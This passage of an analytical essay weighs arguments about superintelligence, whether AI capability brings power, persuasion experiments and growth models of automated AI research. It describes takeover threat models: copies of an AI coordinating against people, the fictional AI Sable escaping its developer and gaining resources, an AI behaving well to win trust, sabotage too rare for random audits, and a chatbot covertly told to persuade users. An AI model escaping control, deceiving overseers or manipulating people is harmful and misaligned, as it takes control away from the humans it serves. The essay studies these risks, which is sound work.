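Aaronson tried to show that the idea of superintelligence makes sense without defining intelligence. In the June exchange, he imagined an AI that responds to everything exactly as Albert Einstein would have done, but thinks a thousand times as fast. It would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours and a decade's in less than four days, so starting from what physicists knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In principle it could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, provided that thinking is a form of computation, which Aaronson took to be common ground. He then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each. Aaronson thought these would soon be the leading intellectual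 force on Earth, and saw no reason not to call them superintelligences.

Aaronson wanted one clear example of a possible superintelligence, so that the remaining disagreement would be about engineering. He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way.

Pinker replied that AI was not moving in that direction, since nobody was mapping Einstein's brain and language models do not think as he did, by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations. He added that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many areas. Einstein was unpersuasive about quantum physics in later life, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save humanity. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to a world government. Speeding up either man would produce the same political advice in seconds. Pinker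 also said that extra speed barely helps with a search through an exponentially large number of theories, and that experiments take time however fast the theorists think.

Aaronson's rejoinder about the search for theories is convincing. The imagined AI is a copy of Einstein running a thousand times faster, so it already has his talent for finding the right theories among the enormous number of wrong ones. Aaronson granted that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a thousand years at his peak, but called this a radical view that needs an argument. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had taken part in the original emails, was less sure. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory, which would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a fast Einstein would probably have produced relativity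 within about a week, but thought nobody could say with confidence how much more would have followed.

If a superintelligence has to be much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, Pinker is right that a fast Einstein would not qualify, because he would still be a poor guide to world politics. A large group of fast copies of the best physicists, novelists, lawyers and negotiators would come much closer. It would combine Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, and it would only require many human abilities to be sped up and copied, not intelligence to be a single quantity. Aaronson's example therefore shows that the idea of superintelligence is coherent, but it is no evidence that current methods will achieve it.

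### The dispute over *g*

The writer Sarah Constantin found an apparent inconsistency in Pinker's position, and Aaronson raised it with him in July 2022. Pinker has long defended the general factor of intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look unrelated, and *g* is the single statistical factor that accounts for much of this shared variation. It also correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. If *g* measures something real, it seems reasonable that a mind could have far more of it than any human has had.

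Pinker answered that *g* is useful for studying differences among humans but irrelevant to AI. He compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers tend to be better fencers and shooters too, so one can extract a common factor from their scores. But that factor doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. A consumer magazine's overall car ratings are similar, since cars with powerful engines often have better sound systems too. Pinker thought *g* probably measures something like the general fitness of the brain, which depends on many different things.

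Pinker also pointed out that if superintelligence meant very high scores on parts of IQ tests, it would have existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code can repeat a string of digits far longer than any person can remember. People who remember longer strings also tend to have larger vocabularies, but the program has no vocabulary. The correlation holds for human brains because they share a design, and it can fail completely for a machine with a different one.

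Pinker is right that a correlation among humans doesn't justify extrapolating to machines. But his reply leaves open whether the abilities of AI systems rise together for other reasons, and there was much less evidence about this in 2022 than there is now.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

Alexander thinks the argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he knows of no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as today's level or just below human ability.

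Alexander then responds on *g*, saying that psychologists have found a similar general factor among rats, and that comparisons of primate species and of birds suggest some species are more able overall. This weakens Pinker's complaint that *g* applies only within the narrow human range. It doesn't show that *g* is a mechanism, and brains that evolved from common ancestors may resemble one another in ways that computers don't. Alexander's evidence about AI is more relevant. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

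Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 can't show whether a model's abilities have a common source. The later model had far more computing power and training data of nearly every kind, so one would expect it to be better at nearly everything either way. Similarly, cars from 2020 have better engines and better sound systems than cars from 1970, but that doesn't mean both improvements came from a single power. A better test would be to compare many models, including models of the same generation, or to train a model on one skill and see how its other skills change.

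In 2024 David Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test generally did well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflected something like intelligence or how much the models had learned. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. They identified these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

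Both studies used models that are now old, and many of the 591 models were variants of one another, so there were fewer independent cases than it seems. The results still suggest that AI abilities tend to rise together without forming a single quantity. For predicting whether AI will surpass people broadly, this tendency matters more than its explanation. If developers keep adding whatever has raised most abilities so far, most abilities will probably keep rising, just as cars kept improving without having a single underlying "car quality".

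However, current AI abilities are uneven. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, while some molecules that AI helped design have failed in human trials. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof immediately, so a model can attempt thousands of problems and learn from the results, whereas a drug trial takes years and gives one answer. This unevenness supports Pinker's view that what a system can do depends on its mechanisms and on the information it can get. It does not imply that the weaker abilities have stopped improving or that they will remain below human level.

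### Pinker's statements about language models

Pinker made several remarks about AI in 2022 and 2023 that we can now compare with what has happened since. The 2022 remarks come from exchanges that Aaronson published, and Alexander quotes the 2023 remark.

| Year | What Pinker wrote or said | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | He doubted that each larger GPT model would avoid the blunders of the one before | Later models easily solve the simple problems that defeated GPT-3 |
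| 2022 | Nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them | People routinely use language models for all three |
| 2022 | AI that drives better than people appeared to be years if not decades away | Waymo sells rides in driverless taxis, but only in certain cities |
| 2023 | He doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially | The length of the software tasks that the best systems can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024 |

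In 2022, GPT-3 made very basic mistakes. It could fail to give the number of trophies on a table after someone put two there and added another. Alexander had predicted that larger models would not make such mistakes, and GPT-4 no longer made them. By October 2026, he could cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

Alexander accuses Pinker of believing, at every stage, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. This is a little unfair. In June 2022 Pinker admitted that language models had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. He said "perhaps" before doubting that further scaling would remove their blunders, and he added that success would not prove him wrong about general intelligence. He also treated whether people think like GPT-3 as a separate question from whether scaling would produce better AI. He noted that GPT-3 needed about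 half a trillion words of training, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Later progress gives no reason to think he was wrong about that difference.

Besides making GPT-3 larger, developers trained later models to follow instructions, to work through problems at length before answering and to use other software. Pinker had argued that a program built to extrapolate text was not set up to handle people's intentions, and instruction training was partly a remedy for this. So he can fairly say that specific engineering produced some of the gains, and that scaling the 2022 recipe further might not have been enough.

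The record still counts against the way Pinker reasoned about AI. He recommends thinking about mechanisms because a system's makeup "determines what it can and can't do". If that is the better way to understand AI, it should also lead to better predictions. But someone who knew GPT-3's mechanism and called it a text extrapolator expected too little, while Alexander, who just expected the next models to be smarter, was right. Pinker's approach did better on driving. He stressed that progress came from years of engineering aimed at that one problem, and driverless taxis did spread slowly, one city at a time. Aaronson had expected regulation and public fear to slow them too, so the technology's limits don't fully explain the slow spread.

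### Which conclusion survives

Pinker's argument supports the conclusion that no algorithm is omnipotent. Every real system has limited information and computing power, and a method that suits one kind of problem will be a poor choice for another. This is a useful objection to the idea that a high enough intelligence could do anything, but the main advocates of a rapid takeoff mostly accept it. Chalmers, for example, grants that physics limits both speed and intelligence.

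The argument gives much less support to the conclusion that no system will surpass people broadly. "Much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks" describes results on a long list of tasks, and a system could achieve those results with one mechanism or many. Aaronson made this point while granting Pinker nearly everything. He imagined that every AI remains a tool with a narrow goal, such as proving a theorem or writing a popular book about psychology, but that each one outperforms the best humans at its goal. For every impressive piece of human work, some machine could then have done it better, even if no single machine had general intelligence.

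Other critics of the word "intelligence" also leave this possibility open. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and notes that Legg and Hutter collected some seventy definitions, no two of which quite agreed. The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, likewise thinks that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that we should be having. Someone who accepts all this and drops the word can still test whether an AI can design a better chip, win a lawsuit or find a flaw in a program.

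Dropping the word "intelligence" changes the argument for a rapid takeoff. Williams points out that each of the enthusiasts' claims combines a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale, and Pinker's objection has more force against their views about scale. As in Chalmers's version of the argument without general intelligence, rapid progress in AI research would improve an AI's abilities in medicine, persuasion or military planning only as far as those abilities are linked to its ability in AI research. Evidence from language models suggests that many abilities would improve too, but others might lag for years because the AI lacked the data or practice to learn them.

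## The argument that capability is not power

Pinker's objection is about how capable AI could become. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and instead ask how much power this would bring.

### Where human power comes from

A popular chart places species on a single scale of intelligence and shows AI quickly overtaking them all. Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a scale exists, but their main objection is that the chart should show power instead of intelligence.

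The evidence for this argument is human history. People today have nearly the same brains as people who lived before agriculture, yet they can alter the planet's climate. The difference in power comes from knowledge, tools and technology. Judged by power alone, modern humans would look superintelligent next to their ancestors.

This comparison varies the tools but not the brains, so it shows that tools matter a great deal, but not what would happen if the brains differed too. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate technology and have not done so. An AI also starts with much of what people have written down. Still, even a very able mind can do very little without money, equipment or allies, so anyone who expects AI to become powerful has to explain how it would get them.

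The next step in the argument is that AI should be compared with people who have the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit, and each has an AI that drafts better arguments than any human lawyer. Each company would beat an opponent without AI, but neither has gained much on the other, and neither AI owns anything or can agree to a settlement.

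Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an awkward case for this view, because a human working with a chess program can hardly improve on the moves it recommends. They think few real tasks resemble chess, because few depend on very fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the rest.

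If many tasks resembled chess, people would keep formal authority but would mostly approve what their AI recommended. They would be safe only if the AI's advice served their interests. In the lawsuit, each company keeps its power only because its AI is actually working for it.

### Power as something people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as having two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems greater power, and greater power leads people to lose control. Most writers on superintelligence expect the first step to happen whatever people do, so they focus on alignment, which means training AI to behave as its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the first step by preventing even very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

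They borrow many of their methods from older kinds of engineering. In computer security, "least privilege" means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. An AI that handles a company's invoices could be allowed to read them and prepare payments, but not to change suppliers' bank details or send large sums. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and designers can make actions reversible. Monitoring lets people step in when a system behaves unexpectedly. The same AI could have much more or much less power depending on these decisions.

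Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every decision is a poor way to oversee AI, because the reviewer either approves decisions without scrutiny or makes the system so slow that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods such as audits, but how well an audit works depends on what could go wrong. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them bad, and an auditor checks 50 at random, the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad decision on the first day and will almost certainly find one within a week. If the AI makes a single disastrous decision, the same audit has a 5% chance of catching it. Random audits that catch common mistakes are therefore likely to miss rare sabotage, which is what people who worry about a deceptive AI fear most.

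Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that its developers could examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to check it. The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable system would behave well for as long as that helped it gain trust, and so would pass tests in minor roles that a clumsier system would fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to the essay and disputes six of its claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough.

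### AI among markets and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, make a related argument in the Knight Institute's *AI as social technology*, published in May 2026. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also help people deal with a society too complicated for any one person to understand. Each does this by discarding information. A buyer can't learn from a price how the factory works, and a census category leaves out most of what is true of the people in it.

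Decisions about which information to discard also distribute power. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed worse grain with just enough good grain to qualify the whole for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. The grades made a national market possible and shifted money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI-generated summaries to have winners and losers in the same way.

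They apply this to the idea that AI could replace officials and carry out a leader's orders perfectly. Much of an official's work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the US Works Progress Administration had to choose between giving the unemployed immediate help and stimulating the economy. A more capable system could better predict the effects of each option, but it could not calculate how much weight each aim deserved. Such a system would also not necessarily make rulers better informed. Chinese provincial officials have manipulated the statistics Beijing uses to judge them, and they could also manipulate the documents that an AI reads. When authoritarian governments suppress open dissent, they also destroy the data from which an AI could learn to predict it.

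These are good reasons to doubt that AI would end politics, but weaker reasons to doubt that an AI could hold power, since human rulers have always governed without knowing the correct way to weigh such aims. Farrell and Shalizi also call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But developers already have these models work on software tasks for hours at a time, and whether a model behaves more like a library or an employee depends partly on how people run it.

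### Many copies

One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could become powerful without being cleverer than people, because so many copies of it could run at once. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

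Round numbers show how such a large figure can arise. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, and

10^30 / (3 × 10^21) ≈ 300 million copies for a year.

The answer depends on both assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be 3 million copies, still far more than the number of people any AI company employs. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise estimated the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night.

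Karnofsky argued that such a population would be dangerous if its members shared an aim that conflicted with ours. They could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and try to obtain computers that nobody could switch off. None of this requires superintelligence, so the argument also avoids Pinker's objection to that concept.

A group does not gain power from numbers alone, however. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service administered some 300 million people. They could do this because they had an army and an organisation behind them, and because many Indians worked for the government. The example counts against Karnofsky in that the larger population did not control its own affairs. It also supports him, because a well-coordinated group can rule a much larger one if enough people cooperate, and copies of a single model might coordinate unusually well.

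The copies would start on a company's chips, in buildings where people maintain the power supply. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, links when AI could sustain itself to progress in humanoid robots. Until machines can do that physical work, an AI that wanted to act against people would still need many of them to keep it running.

### Taking power, and the pressure to give it away

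In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not need anyone to grant it power. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computers, and gets people to work for it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what route a real system would take. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger player, where one can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

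The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Even the best chess program will lose to a competent amateur if it starts with few enough pieces, and an AI with no money, no rights and narrow access would start at a similarly large disadvantage. One possible reply is Yudkowsky's older point that a cleverer mind might find opportunities we don't know about. This reply is more plausible for more capable AIs, and it is hard to test on any existing system.

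A less speculative danger is that people will hand over power willingly. If one trading firm waits an hour for a manager's approval and its rival lets an AI decide at once, the rival may take its business. The firms might all prefer to keep managers in control, but each could still hand control to an AI to avoid losing business to the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with the history of self-driving cars, where companies suffered for being careless. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence after poor safety results and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite social media as a case that went the other way. Competition drove companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. The harm is also harder to trace than that of a car crash, which has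 an obvious cause, and researchers still dispute it.

Companies that give AI too much power suffer in the market when the damage is quick, visible and easy to trace, but market pressure is a poor safeguard when the damage builds up gradually or falls on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may face the strongest pressure to hand decisions to AI. Their claim that people can choose how much power AI has is therefore better supported for a single company than for rivals who do not trust one another.

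### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement.

Most of the agreement concerns the period before "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they all expect AI to be a normal technology. When it automates one part of a job, another part will become the bottleneck, and people will move to tasks that AI can't yet do. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI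 within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

That second point narrows the dispute considerably, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that people could absorb any AI as they absorbed electricity. They think no one will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system could acquire such broad competence only through long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research.

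The two sides also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that present-day AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. But if alignment failed, Narayanan and Kapoor thought other methods of control would help manage the consequences. The "AI 2027" team thought those methods would work on weaker systems but fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

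All five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks too cautious, because an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the statement appeared. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the forecast may hold up longer in biology or chemistry. The solution also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would far outperform humans in relatively few intellectual tasks, although solving the problem gave the model no power over anyone.

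### Persuasion in experiments

Persuasion could turn capability directly into power, because an AI that could talk people into anything would not need hands, money or legal rights. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They expected human persuaders to be close to the limit of what is possible.

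Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders, including experts. The humans were ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat about a non-political topic.

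| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They did only slightly better afterwards, and the difference could be due to chance.

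The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims.

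This counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, that human slowness seldom matters outside tasks such as chess. In these conversations, it accounted for roughly all of the AI's lead. But the experiment did not test people working with AI, which is the comparison they care about. The coached debaters could study the AI beforehand but had to write their own messages.

That result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction, since people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. But people often give to charity without being persuaded, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed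 an earlier test with a larger sum, £20, for this reason.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

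Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who had not. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

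The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Converted to votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue its side. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received an argument because of the instructions. That is still only a fifth of the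 effect of the open conversation, which suggests that passing remarks were much less persuasive than sustained argument.

Users in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train a model for persuasion. A determined company might therefore achieve more, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

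The two experiments fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction well. The capability is superhuman, at least in text, but its effect depends on whether people choose to have the conversation. Neither experiment covers the case that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI needs the help of a few particular people and can approach many. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an AI that approached 500 people would have a 99% chance of persuading at least one. But the people it failed to persuade would have a reason to raise the alarm, so its success would depend on whether anyone listened to them in time.

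### The limits of forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple tools. They reasoned that much of the remaining error in these forecasts comes from chance.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% every time will score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% will score 0.22. Nobody can average better than 0.21 without knowing more about the individual events, so trained people who are already close to the right probability leave very little room for improvement.

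But a forecaster who has read more or noticed a pattern may be able to predict what looks like pure chance to another. If half the events really have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, a forecaster who can tell them apart will score about 0.15. So the prediction holds only if expert teams have already found nearly all the useful information. An AI that can read far more than any team is a good test of that.

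In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test called ForecastBench, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. It projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. The models in that comparison are now old, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull clearly ahead of people. A tie would be compatible with that prediction, but a lead that kept growing over teams of people using simple tools would refute it.

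### Finding flaws and fixing them

In computer security, finding a flaw in a program does not by itself make anyone safer. AI systems found thousands of flaws in 2026, but maintainers have to confirm each one and write a fix, and then users have to install it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and an AI can send them reports faster than they can read them. Attackers face obstacles too, since most flaws are useless without a victim who runs the affected software and has something worth stealing.

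Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first and repair what they find. This holds only if an organisation can make repairs quickly. Otherwise, a growing list of known flaws might help attackers more than it helps the organisation. The same capability can therefore increase one group's power and reduce another's.

### Danger without an explosion

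Much of the debate about AI safety concerns whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says he is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion, and suggests that an intelligence explosion may be the wrong frame for thinking about safety.

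The distinction between capability and power gives his doubt some support. Karnofsky's workforce of human-level copies would be dangerous even if none of them improved itself. A persuasive chatbot could help a government or company that controlled it, even if AI never got better at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about harms like the second, in which people use AI to concentrate wealth, monitor citizens or weaken democratic institutions.

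An intelligence explosion would still matter for policy. If a single runaway system is the main danger, it makes sense to restrict the most capable models to a very small group. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it would give that group enormous power. They would rather spread AI widely so that many people could use it to defend themselves. But wide access would be reckless if any one user could set off an uncontrollable takeoff.

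## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Automated AI research would keep accelerating only if each improvement sped up the research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Since 2025, researchers have built models to estimate which effect is stronger. Most of these models cover a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data alone make AI progress accelerate while the number of chips stays fixed. This is probably the quickest route to a takeoff, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips and the factories that make them take years to build.

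### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces the model with an example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the easiest ideas are then gone and the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but progress slows. If the second doubling had taken only three papers, two AIs would have finished in a month and a half, and progress would have sped up.

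Continued acceleration depends on whether each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Researchers measure this with the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

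To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Meanwhile the AI workforce has also doubled, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workforce gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

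If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so efficiency grows exponentially. The table shows the length of each doubling in months when the first takes six.

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 87 |
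| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. From the same starting point, this takes 27 years if *r* is 0.7, five years if it is 1, and a little over three years if it is 1.2.

Economists usually write the model with two parameters in place of *r*. If *A* is the efficiency of software and *L* is research labour, then

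rate of change of *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. Most economists expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Once AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates when λ exceeds β, and *r* is λ/β. The formula for doubling times above assumes that λ is 1. With more duplication, the exponent becomes λ(1/*r* − 1), so doubling times change more gradually, but the threshold for *r* is still 1.

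### Why the infinite endpoint is not a prediction

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the doublings would take 6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + … months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months, so the formula implies infinitely efficient software by then. Nobody who uses the model expects this. Physics limits what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches that limit.

Each round of improvement also takes some minimum amount of time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes a more plausible course, in which progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI takes over more of the work. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and later it levels off near some limit. The formula could fit the period of acceleration well but be wrong about everything after it.

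Even a measure that goes to infinity might not mean unlimited intelligence. For example, if a system stops making mistakes at one kind of task, its average time between mistakes on that task becomes infinite, but it could still be hopeless at other tasks.

### The argument from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad bases much of his case against an intelligence explosion on the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that bottlenecks and limited resources would slow a self-improving AI too, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. He thinks anyone who predicts sustained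 acceleration needs strong evidence, and that nobody has supplied it.

The growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so Thorstad's examples count against an explosion only if ideas get harder to find quickly enough to push *r* below 1. Moore's law does not meet that condition. Forethought reports that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. Faster chips didn't automatically produce more chip researchers, so chip research did not explode. In automated AI research, better software would supply more researchers, but it would not supply equipment, which accounted for part of the spending on chip research.

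The chess example depends on how one measures progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. The growth model partly avoids this problem because efficiency has a natural unit, the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to meet because it depends on how well anyone can estimate *r*.

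### Forethought's estimates

AI does not yet do all AI research, so researchers have to estimate *r* from the progress humans have made. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought took a median efficiency gain of 28% a year from an earlier analysis by other researchers. It divided this by the growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year, to get an *r* of 4. The other figures in the table come from the research group Epoch AI.

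| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
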